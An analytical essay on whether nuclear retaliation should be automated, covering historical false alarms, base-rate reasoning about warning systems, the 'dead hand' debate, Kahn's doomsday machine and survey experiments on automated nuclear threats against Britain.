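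On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it looked like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, and aides activated his nuclear briefcase. Within minutes officers could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Some specialists think later accounts exaggerated the danger. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, but no radar could have shown the crews that Norway had announced the launch.

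None of these events would have triggered a system like Perimeter, which waits for signs of a nuclear explosion on its own territory. They are therefore mainly evidence against letting a computer launch on warning. In 1979 and 1983, such a computer might have received exactly the evidence of an attack that its programmers had specified.

### What an alarm is worth

Officers were right to doubt these alarms, partly because nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very good warning system will be false.

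An imaginary warning system detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day, or about one every 27 years. If the chance of an attack on any peacetime day is 1 in 10 million, then 10 billion such days would include 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also produce about a million false alarms, so an alarm would have only about a 0.1% chance of being real.

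Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 1,000. In 10 million such days there would be 10,000 attacks, and the system would give 9,900 correct alarms and only about 1,000 false ones. An alarm from the same system would then have about a 91% chance of being real.

| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, one warning system | 1 in 10 million | About 0.1% |
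| Severe crisis, one warning system | 1 in 1,000 | About 91% |
| Peacetime, two independent systems both give an alarm | 1 in 10 million | About 91% |
| Peacetime, one system with a tenth as many false alarms | 1 in 10 million | About 1% |

The table also shows why the United States wants confirmation from two kinds of sensor. Confirmation from a second system is as strong a sign of a real attack as a change from peace to severe crisis, but only if the two systems don't fail for the same reason. In 1979 the fault was in the computers that fed the displays, so screens in several command centres were wrong at the same time. Officers had to check the separate sensor stations for independent evidence.

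A 91% chance would just exceed the 90% threshold from the earlier example. But if missiles are already in the air, firing back cannot destroy them on the ground, so it prevents less damage than a first strike would. A leader should therefore want even more certainty before launching, particularly if submarines could still retaliate after the attack.

### When knowledge of context helps and when it misleads

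The sensors cannot supply the middle column of the table. Someone has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, using what they know about the other government and recent world events. Horowitz and colleagues argue that this would be very hard to automate. People writing rules for such a system do not know for certain what preparations for a surprise nuclear attack would look like. A machine-learning system has no past examples to learn from, so at best it could report that something was unusual. A country preparing to attack may also look much like one preparing to respond to an attack it fears.

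Programmers could let officials set this number by hand as a crisis developed. Officials would then make part of the judgement themselves, but they would have to make it before the alarm, without knowing whether the report would show five missiles or 500.

People can also get the context badly wrong. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a computer program called VRYAN that compared Soviet and American power. It was meant to warn leaders when they would need to strike first to prevent the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Horowitz and colleagues describe how intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what their leaders already feared, and the program's results then strengthened those fears. In November 1983, weeks after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it thought a NATO exercise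 called Able Archer might be cover for a real attack.

Leaders in that state of mind might have treated the chance of an attack as 1 in 1,000 when it was far lower. They would then have judged an alarm that was almost certainly false to be about 91% likely to be true. People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warning. On the morning of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took their call was expecting American bombers and told them not to worry.

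Human judgement protects against false alarms mainly when political leaders have a fairly accurate view of the adversary. It may fail in the worst crises, when fear makes every signal look threatening. But a frightened government would probably build the same fears into a computer, as the Soviet Union did with VRYAN, and nobody could then question the result before launch.

### Two automated systems facing each other

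The danger could grow if both sides automated their forces. Suppose country A's software detects country B's bombers moving to other airfields and prepares A's missiles for launch. B's software detects the preparations and shortens the time it will wait before firing. A's software detects this and accepts weaker evidence of an attack. Both programs could follow their instructions and still bring the countries close to war before any leader understood what was happening. Engineers call such a system tightly coupled, because one action leads directly to another with little time for people to step in.

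Writers on military AI often compare this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators traced the start of the crash to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold faster when trading was busier and took no account of the price. Programs at high-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which made trading busier still. In one period of 14 seconds, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash the selling program caused.

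The crash shows that programs can produce a result that none of their designers wanted, but it can't be used to estimate how likely this would be with nuclear weapons. Trading programs react to one another thousands of times a second, while nuclear warning systems would have far fewer events to respond to, and designers could make them ignore small changes in readiness. However, the comparison also understates the danger, because the exchange could pause the market and officials later cancelled thousands of trades, whereas two hostile states have no authority above them to step in and nobody can cancel a missile strike.

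The outcome would also depend on what each system responded to. If two systems reacted to each other's preparations, they could escalate without any mistake. Two systems like Perimeter, set to launch without officers, could not escalate this way because each would react only after an explosion. But if one launched in error, its missiles would cause explosions, and the other would respond as designed.

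### Whether AI could prevent false alarms

Supporters of AI in early warning reply that better software could prevent many of these errors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several possible uses. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of real ones, or detect that a sensor was behaving strangely. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, a student essay, adds that stress may lead a human operator to misjudge an alarm but would not affect a computer's analysis.

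The reply is partly convincing for the four false warnings. A better comparison of heat signatures might have prevented the mistake of 1983. Software that checked for faulty equipment might have detected the inconsistent messages of 1980, or the mismatch in 1979 between the attack shown on the screens and the sensor data. Such software would have helped much less in 1995, when the rocket was real and the crews needed to receive Norway's message. Agahi similarly writes that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether it is a threat.

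Better software alone would also have limited benefits. If AI cut false alarms to a tenth of their former rate, an alarm in peacetime would still have only about a 1% chance of being real. For an alarm from a single system to have a 90% chance of being real, the chance of a false alarm would have to be about 1 in 90 million per day, or one false alarm in roughly 250,000 years. Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing, especially since the system would need to perform as well in war as in peace. Using independent sensors is a more realistic way to reach 90%, provided that they don't all depend on the same software.

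Fewer false alarms would help a president as much as a launch computer, so the reply is a good argument for AI in decision support but does not by itself support automated launch. Even in that role, much depends on how the software presents its findings. Horowitz and colleagues note that Oko had measured only a flash, but Petrov's screen displayed "launch". If it had reported a flash, he would have needed another step to interpret it, but he could have seen the uncertainty more easily. Nazir and Imtiaz point out that Petrov knew how his satellites worked and how they could fail. An official who received a 94% probability of attack from a system that nobody could explain would have much less reason to question the figure.

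Nazir and Imtiaz favour a "default-to-delay" design, in which unusual data make the system slow down instead of raising the alarm faster. A state with submarines at sea could accept this delay fairly easily, because it could still retaliate later. But the delay could leave a state unable to retaliate if its leaders and missiles were unlikely to survive the first few minutes of an attack.

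## The view that automatic retaliation would strengthen deterrence

Supporters of automatic retaliation worry that a state's leaders and missiles might not survive the first few minutes of an attack. An enemy who believed this could hope to strike and suffer little in return. But if a computer would retaliate even after the leaders were dead, the enemy would gain nothing by killing them. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who specialise in nuclear deterrence, made the best-known recent case for an American system of this kind in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), published in the online magazine War on the Rocks.

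### Less time to respond

Lowther and McGiffin divide nuclear command into three tasks: detecting an attack, deciding on a response and directing the forces. In the 1950s Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, which left time for all three. Ballistic missiles cut the flight time to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin fear that newer Russian and Chinese weapons could leave a president with six minutes at most.

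One reason is hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at about five times the speed of sound. A RAND engineer quoted in the article thinks such a missile might strike six minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles separate from a ballistic missile and glide through the atmosphere at nearly 20 times the speed of sound, manoeuvring so that their target stays unclear until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but fly low and take indirect routes that radar may miss. An enemy might fire them first to destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

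Deterrence, in their account, depends on an adversary believing that it can't destroy the United States by surprise, prevent retaliation or stop the president from commanding the forces. They think this belief is weakening, and they considered four ways to restore it:

| Option | What the United States would do | Main drawbacks they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger second-strike capability | Build forces that could absorb a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains | Many Americans would die first, perhaps including the leadership, and the military would have to rewrite its modernisation plans |
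| Pre-emption | Improve intelligence on enemy preparations and strike first if an attack seemed imminent | The policy would be "antithetical to American values" |
| Equal danger | Put missiles close to the adversary so that its leaders also had little time, then negotiate limits | Fear of surprise attack could destabilise both sides, and one power could refuse to negotiate |
| Automated response | Let an AI system detect an attack and order a response that the president had approved in advance | AI fails in many ways, and its designers might lose control of it |

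They base the third option on a historical precedent. In their view, similar pressure led the United States and the Soviet Union to give up their intermediate-range missiles in a 1987 treaty.

### What Lowther and McGiffin would automate

In the fourth option, the president would decide beforehand how to respond to various kinds of attack. The AI system would detect an attack, choose the most suitable approved response and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin point out that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would assess the incoming attack and select the response itself.

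They thought a narrow system with planned responses was more feasible than one that learned for itself, because the program that mastered the board game Go learned by playing huge numbers of games, and nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They expected AI to ease the time pressure only "to a small degree", and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time available, whichever option the country chose.

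Critics mostly ignored these reservations. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarised the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, and *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argued that the United States should not pursue a dead hand. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) replied that the original article's title was meant to provoke and that its argument was more nuanced. He was right about the article's tone, but the system it described would still have automated the launch, because no person would act between the warning and the launch.

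Lowther and McGiffin gave a fuller design five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. This would correct a weakness, since presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would otherwise face the decision without practice.

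The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warnings faster and show the president which previously chosen response best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorise it by itself. In a crisis, a president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, hoping to encourage restraint.

To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before passing on a finding, and any disagreement would bring in a person. If three algorithms each made a mistake in 1 of 100 cases, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong only once in a million cases. However, developers would have to train all three on simulated attacks. If a flaw in the simulations misled every algorithm in 1 of 1,000 cases, the combined system would fail about 1,000 times as often as it would if the mistakes were unrelated.

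Lowther and McGiffin write that their design avoids giving AI "decision-making authority". This is true of the choice of responses, which the president would make in advance. In automatic mode, though, software would still decide whether an attack was real, as Petrov had to in 1983, and which of the president's scenarios it resembled.

A faster computer would also help against only some of the weapons they describe. A glide vehicle launches on a large rocket that infrared satellites can detect, and it is not much faster than the warheads ballistic missiles have carried for decades. If no sensor detects a stealthy cruise missile, the computer has nothing to respond to until the missile explodes. A faster computer would be more useful against the six-minute hypersonic missile, but that missile must be launched from fairly close to its target. Even then, the United States would need to respond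 within six minutes only if it could not retaliate afterwards.

### Waiting out a doubtful warning

A different argument for automation is that a system of last resort lets a leader wait out an uncertain warning instead of launching for fear of being killed before retaliating. Yarynich made this argument for Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin also suggest that the Soviet Union built Perimeter partly so that its leaders could ride out a first strike and still be able to retaliate.

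However, the leader would have to trust the system. A leader who doubted that it would work might launch early anyway, and one who trusted it too much might leave it on for too long.

The argument supports Perimeter, which responds only after explosions, much better than it supports Lowther and McGiffin's own design. Their automatic mode would respond to weapons still in flight, so leaders who switched it on could not wait to see whether the warning was real. The design would offer the benefit they attribute to Perimeter only if it delayed the response until after the first explosions.

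People could provide the same reassurance. Officers in a protected bunker, or a submarine captain with a letter of last resort, can also retaliate after a leader's death, so the leader doesn't have to launch early. Replacing those officers with a computer adds only a guarantee that nobody will refuse to launch. A leader who expected widespread refusal might value that guarantee, but using a computer would also remove the last people who could notice a mistake.

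### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, examined automatic retaliation in its most extreme form in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In an extract that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would lie deep underground, connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device.

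According to John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable.

A doomsday machine would be as frightening as a deterrent can be, because it would kill everyone on Earth. Nobody could talk it out of acting, and any foreign leader could understand the threat. It would also be cheap if it let a country stop paying for most other defences. Leaving aside coding errors, which he considered important, Herman Kahn called the machine the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack. In a longer version of the passage, in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, he added that it minimised the chance of accidents or miscalculation, presumably because other governments would be extremely careful around it. That claim is much harder to accept once coding errors are included.

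Kahn still found the machine totally unsatisfactory because it was not controllable enough. He insisted on asking what would happen if deterrence failed, and here failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Putting leaders in charge of the device would not have satisfied him either. He doubted that the United States or NATO would pay billions to give a few individuals this power over the whole world. He thought most leaders, if forced to choose, would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack or make concessions close to surrender.

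Kahn also imagined a version that punished lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of forbidden acts, and a well-informed computer would blow up the world if the Soviet Union committed any of them. But he expected the Soviets to rush to build a machine with their own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side to build one.

A third device, the Homicide Pact Machine, is closer to modern proposals. A nuclear attack would automatically lead to the destruction of both countries, though not of the whole world. Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a milder form.

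Lowther and McGiffin can reply that Kahn was criticising something far worse than their system, which could include limited responses and which a president could switch off. This answers his complaint about the number of deaths, but only partly answers the one about control. The president could switch the system off before an attack but might not have time to stop it after a false alarm. Their system is also still open to Kahn's objection that a deterrent that fails very rarely may be a bad one if each failure is catastrophic.

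### Weighing accidents against attacks

Kahn once asked people to choose between a nuclear force that an enemy could not destroy but that carried a 1% risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most people chose the second, according to Wohlstetter. Whether they were right depends on how likely such an attack was.

A simple calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a country's warning system produces 0.1 serious false alarms a year, or one every ten years. People would launch by mistake in 1 of every 1,000 such alarms, and a computer in 1 of every 100. These numbers are guesses, chosen only for illustration. The expected number of accidental launches each year would be:

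- With people: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001
- With the computer: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Automation therefore adds 0.0009 accidental launches a year. If an accidental nuclear war would be as bad as a deliberate one, automation makes the country safer only if it cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.0009.

Even a small annual risk of accidental launch builds up over time. If the risk is 0.01% a year with people in charge, the chance of at least one accidental launch over 50 years is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50, or about 0.5%. If the risk is 0.1% a year with the computer in charge, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^50, or about 4.9%.

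The benefit depends on how likely an attack was to begin with and how many attacks automation would prevent:

| Yearly chance of attack without automation | Share of attacks that automation prevents | Reduction in the yearly chance of attack | Net change in yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | All | 0.0005 | Up by 0.0004 |
| 0.002 | A quarter | 0.0005 | Up by 0.0004 |
| 0.002 | Half | 0.001 | Down by 0.0001 |
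| 0.01 | Half | 0.005 | Down by 0.0041 |

The values in the second column are likely to be small for many countries. Automation would deter an enemy who hoped to escape retaliation by killing the leadership. It would have much less effect on one who already expected retaliation and attacked anyway, perhaps from panic or because of a false alarm. If only a tenth of possible attacks depended on the hope of escaping retaliation, the yearly chance of attack would have to be above 0.9% for automation to help.

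Supporters can reasonably dispute the other numbers. If the computer made only half as many mistakes as people, automation would reduce accidents and be justified even without a deterrent effect. A president could also turn the system on only in a crisis. If it were on for two weeks a year, and false alarms were no more frequent then, it would add only about 0.00003 accidental launches a year. Even if false alarms were ten times as frequent during those weeks, it would add about 0.0003, a third of the original figure.

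The numbers are better still for a system that waits for explosions before launching. Suppose that false signs of a nuclear explosion, together with a loss of contact, occur once in 1,000 years, and the computer launches in 1% of those cases. The computer would cause 0.00001 accidental launches a year. If its existence also made leaders half as likely to launch on a false alarm, the accidental launches they cause would fall from 0.0001 to 0.00005 a year. The total would be 0.00006, compared with 0.0001 for people alone. This is a serious argument for a system of last resort, although a crew in a bunker might do as well or better.

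Nobody can test these guesses well enough to settle the matter. To be 95% confident that a computer would launch wrongly in fewer than 1 of 100 alarms, engineers would need to see it handle about 300 real alarms without a mistake. At one alarm every ten years, this would take 3,000 years. Simulated alarms would be quicker, but designers would have to anticipate unfamiliar errors to include them.

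The chance of a deliberate attack is just as uncertain. No nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack in more than 75 years. If the yearly chance was constant, this record is compatible with anything from almost zero to nearly 4%. The 0.09% needed to justify automation is well inside that range, so two careful people could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

### Forces that would survive an attack

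Automation offers less to a country whose enemies already expect it to retaliate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an introduction to an essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, explains that a deterrent depends on what a country would have left after an attack, not what it has beforehand. An enemy who destroyed every American silo and bomber base would still face the submarines at sea. A computer might make that retaliation slightly more certain, but the enemy would already have little reason to attack.

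Lowther and McGiffin could answer that an enemy might destroy the command system that sends submarines their orders. This is a fair objection, and Chambers and colleagues had a similar worry. But for decapitation to work, the enemy would have to kill or cut off everyone who could give a valid order, including the president's successors, before any of them acted. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the United States has planned extensively for such an attack and has redundancy in its system. In his view, removing human decisions "adds substantial risk for minimal benefit". Outsiders can't check how well these secret arrangements would work. Britain's letters of last resort serve a similar purpose, since an enemy could not count on escaping retaliation by destroying London.

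Lowther and McGiffin recognised that stronger second-strike forces might deter an attack, and put them first among the alternatives. They expected the change to be expensive, in a programme already estimated to cost $494 billion over ten years. Kahn's advice supports the expense, because he wanted nuclear powers to fear accidental war so much that they would accept large peacetime costs, and even weaker forces, to make it less likely.

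The argument from submarines holds only while enemies cannot find the submarines. McGuire doubts that the United States can count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years, because AI may pick out faint traces of them in data from satellites and undersea sensors. Vaddi does not think this is close to happening. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons for doubt. Searching the oceans would require enormous numbers of sensors, with better batteries and smaller electronics. Underwater drones would also have to stay quiet for long periods and send their findings through water, which makes communication difficult.

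Horowitz thinks missiles on trucks would be hard to eliminate too. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at roughly the same time, pass their locations to its own forces and hit them before they moved, and any launcher it missed could still fire. These obstacles protect a second strike even if the attacker's AI can find many of the weapons, although a country with few launchers can lose fewer of them before it is unable to retaliate.

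### Which states would be most tempted

Horowitz expects that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it will be to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A state that fears losing everything in the first few minutes may accept more errors in return for speed, which a confident state has little need to do. This prediction is tentative because there is still very little evidence about how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems.

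The Soviet record gives it some support, since Danilevich thought that better warning and readier missiles had made automatic triggers unnecessary. Britain and France also support it, since their arsenals are small but both can keep submarines at sea and have promised human control. Whether enough weapons and people would survive an attack matters more than how many weapons a country has.

Russia is harder to classify because it has submarines, truck-mounted missiles and one of the world's two largest arsenals. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies heavily on nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's. This could explain its interest in crewless weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

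McGuire also thinks Russia has more use for automation than the United States, but for a different reason. He told ChinaTalk that Russian leaders do not trust their people to launch and that their military is less professional, so an automated system might suit Russia if an attack killed its leadership. American leaders, he said, can be confident that their forces would obey a launch order. On this view, the United States has no "dead hand gap" to close, because it doesn't have the problem Perimeter was meant to solve.

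McGuire's explanation only partly fits the evidence. Perimeter appears to leave the final decision to officers in a bunker, which would be an odd design if leaders mainly feared that officers would refuse. But it does bypass the normal chain of command, so leaders need fewer people to cooperate. McGuire is also a former American official comparing his own country's forces with a rival's, and he offered no evidence on how Russian crews would behave.

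Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation because they may see their forces as highly vulnerable. North Korea is the clearer case because its law already calls for automatic retaliation if its leadership is attacked, though officers would probably carry out the retaliation. Pakistan makes launch decisions more collectively, so killing one leader would do less to prevent retaliation. It has also publicly supported human control, which counts slightly against Horowitz's prediction, but such a statement is easy to make and Pakistan might abandon that position in a crisis.

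Kahn thought the United States and the Soviet Union would refuse to build a doomsday machine mainly because both had so much to lose. He worried more about a future state that was technically capable of building one and "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". He had China in mind, but Wohlstetter thinks the description suits Iran, Pakistan and North Korea better.

The states with the most reason to want automatic retaliation may be the least able to build it safely. Suppose a vulnerable state faces a 1% yearly chance of a decapitation attack and automation would halve it, preventing an average of 0.005 attacks a year. With the false-alarm rate and computer from the earlier example, automation would add only 0.0009 accidental launches a year. But a poorer state is likely to have fewer satellites and radars to check a warning. If it had one serious false alarm a year, and its computer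 launched wrongly in 1 of 50, automation would add about 0.019 accidental launches a year, nearly four times the number of attacks it would prevent.

Some leaders might still choose automatic retaliation because others would suffer much of the harm from an accident. A ruler who expects to die in any successful attack may care more about preventing one than about an accident that kills people elsewhere. Kahn warned against frightening neutral countries for this reason, writing that most of the world's people did not see the Cold War as their quarrel but felt that the world was theirs. But a stronger power hit by an accidental launch would probably retaliate and kill the ruler too, so even a selfish dictator has some reason to keep a person in charge.

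A treaty could reduce the danger by requiring a person to take part in every launch decision. Horowitz supports such measures but expects states less sure of their second-strike capability to be less willing to sign, because they may think the benefit of an automatic trigger outweighs its risks.

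## Would an automated threat compel better than a human one?

The case for automatic retaliation is about a state preventing an attack on itself. But a state could also threaten automatic launch to take something from a neighbour, or to keep what it had just taken. Secure submarines would do little to remove this temptation, because they help a state retaliate after a first strike, and this state would want a more frightening threat.

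### Why it is harder to make a state act than to stop it

Scholars generally consider it harder to compel a government to act than to deter it from acting. A deterred leader never has to admit that a threat worked, because outsiders can't tell whether the government backed down or never meant to invade. Compellence requires a visible change, such as pulling back an army, usually by a deadline. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives further reasons why compellence is harder. Leaders dislike the embarrassment of giving in, and people tend to be more determined to keep what they have than to gain something new. A concession may also leave the target weaker when the next demand comes.

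Schelling, who first clearly distinguished deterring from compelling, thought that a target being compelled must also expect to be spared if it complies, as in his account of wartime bargaining. A government being deterred knows how to stay safe, because it only has to go on as before. A government ordered out of a province has to guess how far it must withdraw and whether another demand will follow. If it expects an attack either way, it has little reason to withdraw.

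### A game of chicken

A threat is credible to the degree that its target believes it would be carried out. Nuclear threats against a state that can retaliate have little credibility, since carrying them out would be close to suicide. Schelling's solution was brinkmanship, which means coercing an adversary by raising a shared risk of disaster. He imagined two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to push the other off, but one can dance on loose gravel until the other gives in.

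Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), use the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to illustrate the theory. President Kennedy's naval quarantine raised the possibility that ships would open fire, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was less willing to accept the risk of escalation.

Strategists often compare such a crisis to chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. With invented numbers, two countries disputing a province might face these outcomes:

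| | B holds firm | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds firm** | Nuclear war: each loses 1,000 | A gains 50, B loses 50 |
| **A gives way** | A loses 50, B gains 50 | Nothing changes |

In a game of chicken, if B sees A throw its steering wheel out of the window, B can only choose between swerving, which loses 50, and crashing, which loses 1,000. An automated launch system could have the same effect. A leader who has made a nuclear threat might back down at the last moment, but a computer will carry it out regardless of the consequences unless someone has programmed it to take them into account. However, the tactic fails if B isn't looking, and it is disastrous if B throws out its own wheel at the same time.

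In a real crisis nuclear war is a risk rather than a certainty. Let q be the target's estimate of the chance of nuclear use if it defies the threat, L its loss from nuclear use, and V the value of what it would have to concede. The target should yield when:

q × L > V

If L is 1,000 and V is 50, the target should yield once q exceeds 5%. Suppose the target puts the chance that the other side's leader would launch at 3%. Defiance then has an expected loss of 30, which is less than 50, so the target defies. If an automated system raises the estimate to 8%, the expected loss becomes 80 and the target yields.

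This assumes that yielding makes the target safe. If there is also a chance r of nuclear use after it yields, perhaps because the computer makes a mistake, the target should yield only when:

(q − r) × L > V

Suppose the automated system raises q to 8% but also has a 4% chance of launching even if the target obeys. Yielding then reduces the risk by only four percentage points, which is worth 40, so the target should defy the threat after all. An unreliable machine, though frightening, may be less useful for coercion because obeying gives the target less protection.

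A machine that nobody can stop from launching also prevents the leader making the threat from calling off the strike, for instance if the target offers half of what the leader demanded. An override would let the leader call it off, but a target that knew about the override would again be unsure what the leader would do.

### The Estonia experiments

No state has openly made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain how they would respond to one. Their scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

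In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it, and Russia's AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order to his military. The automated version added that the system was switched on.

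Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO stayed behind it. They also said whether they would support British participation in a NATO operation that crossed the line. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times and registered their predictions in advance.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
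|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without (not significant) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without (not significant) |

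In the first public study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human one. But 42% to 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version.

For the second study, the researchers removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They thought this wording might have exaggerated the contrast, especially since a real system might have an override. The public still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

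Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make the public see Russia as more threatening, favour higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. None of these differences was significant in the first study, possibly because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed opinion close to its limit. If the result is right, automating a nuclear threat adds less to the hostility of the target's public than Schwartz and Horowitz expected.

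### Members of Parliament

The polling company YouGov recruited the 117 MPs, and the mix of parties was close to that of the House of Commons. Because the sample was so small, the researchers showed every MP both versions of the threat, in random order. The MPs thought Russia almost equally likely to carry out either threat, yet support for defying the automated one was about nine percentage points lower, a difference of roughly ten MPs.

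*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports how MPs responded to a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. They read this warning before either nuclear threat. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, MPs averaged 2.5 after the vague warning, 2.8 after the human threat and 3.0 after the automated one. Making the nuclear threat explicit therefore had about twice as much effect on this scale as automating it. The nine-point result comes from dividing the same answers into support and non-support, which makes automation look more important. The difference between the automated and human threats is statistically significant on both measures, but it is small and comes from one group of MPs.

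The published figures differ between publications. *International Organization* published the study online in January 2026 with a p-value of about 0.02 for the nine-point result, where the earlier version had 0.01. Both values mean that so large a difference would be unlikely if automation had no effect. In a magazine article that August, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) wrote that automation made the public "over 13" points more likely to believe Russia would launch. The clearly documented figure is 12.3 points, which the journal article gives for the first study; it uses "over thirteen" for the fear of accidents. The magazine figure may come from the second study, since the magazine article mentions over 1,000 citizens, but the main text of the journal article gives no figure for that study.

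Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs might back down without finding the automated threat more credible. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology that nobody can reason with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more readily forgive a retreat from an unprecedented machine than from an ordinary threat, in which case automation works partly by giving politicians an excuse to back down. The study did not test either explanation.

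Respondents' answers fit poorly with the yielding condition. Among MPs, the average gap between the perceived risk of defying Russia and the perceived risk of an accident without defiance was 12.2 points when Putin was in charge and 10.9 points when the computer was. In the first public study, automation raised both perceived risks by about the same amount. On these averages, obeying the automated threat offered no more protection than obeying the human one, yet people were less willing to defy it. They may have expected the danger of an accident to pass once the crisis was over, or they may have found the machine more frightening. Real leaders might also react to dread this way, so a coercer could benefit from automation even if the target, after careful calculation, would find no extra reason to yield.

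### What the experiments leave out

The scenario may not test compellence. Russia has already taken the territory and is threatening NATO to stop it from intervening, which looks like deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the threat could also count as compellence, because Russia is trying to make NATO abandon an existing promise to defend its members. Still, NATO could comply by not attacking. A demand that NATO withdraw troops from Poland would be a harder test, because NATO would have to take a visible step and might expect further demands.

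The respondents also judged alone, without colleagues, allies or generals to argue with. A British government would have to consider what giving way would do to NATO and whether Russia would threaten another member next. This might make ministers more willing to resist than the MPs were, although access to secret intelligence might also make them more frightened.

The experiments measured how people react to a threat but did not test whether a leader would want to build the system. A rough calculation shows why a leader might not. Suppose a human threat makes the target yield in 50 of 100 similar crises, and the leader always backs down in the other 50. Automation raises the number of successes by nine, to 59. In the remaining 41 crises, the target defies the threat and the computer launches. The leader gains nine successes but also carries out 41 nuclear attacks, each of which could bring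 retaliation.

These numbers are deliberately extreme. Some leaders would carry out their threats, and a computer might fail to launch. Survey answers are also an imperfect guide to what governments would do. But even if the computer launched in only one in ten cases of defiance, it would carry out about four nuclear attacks for nine extra victories. An automated threat would have to work almost every time to be a sensible way of gaining territory, but most of the MPs did not change their minds.

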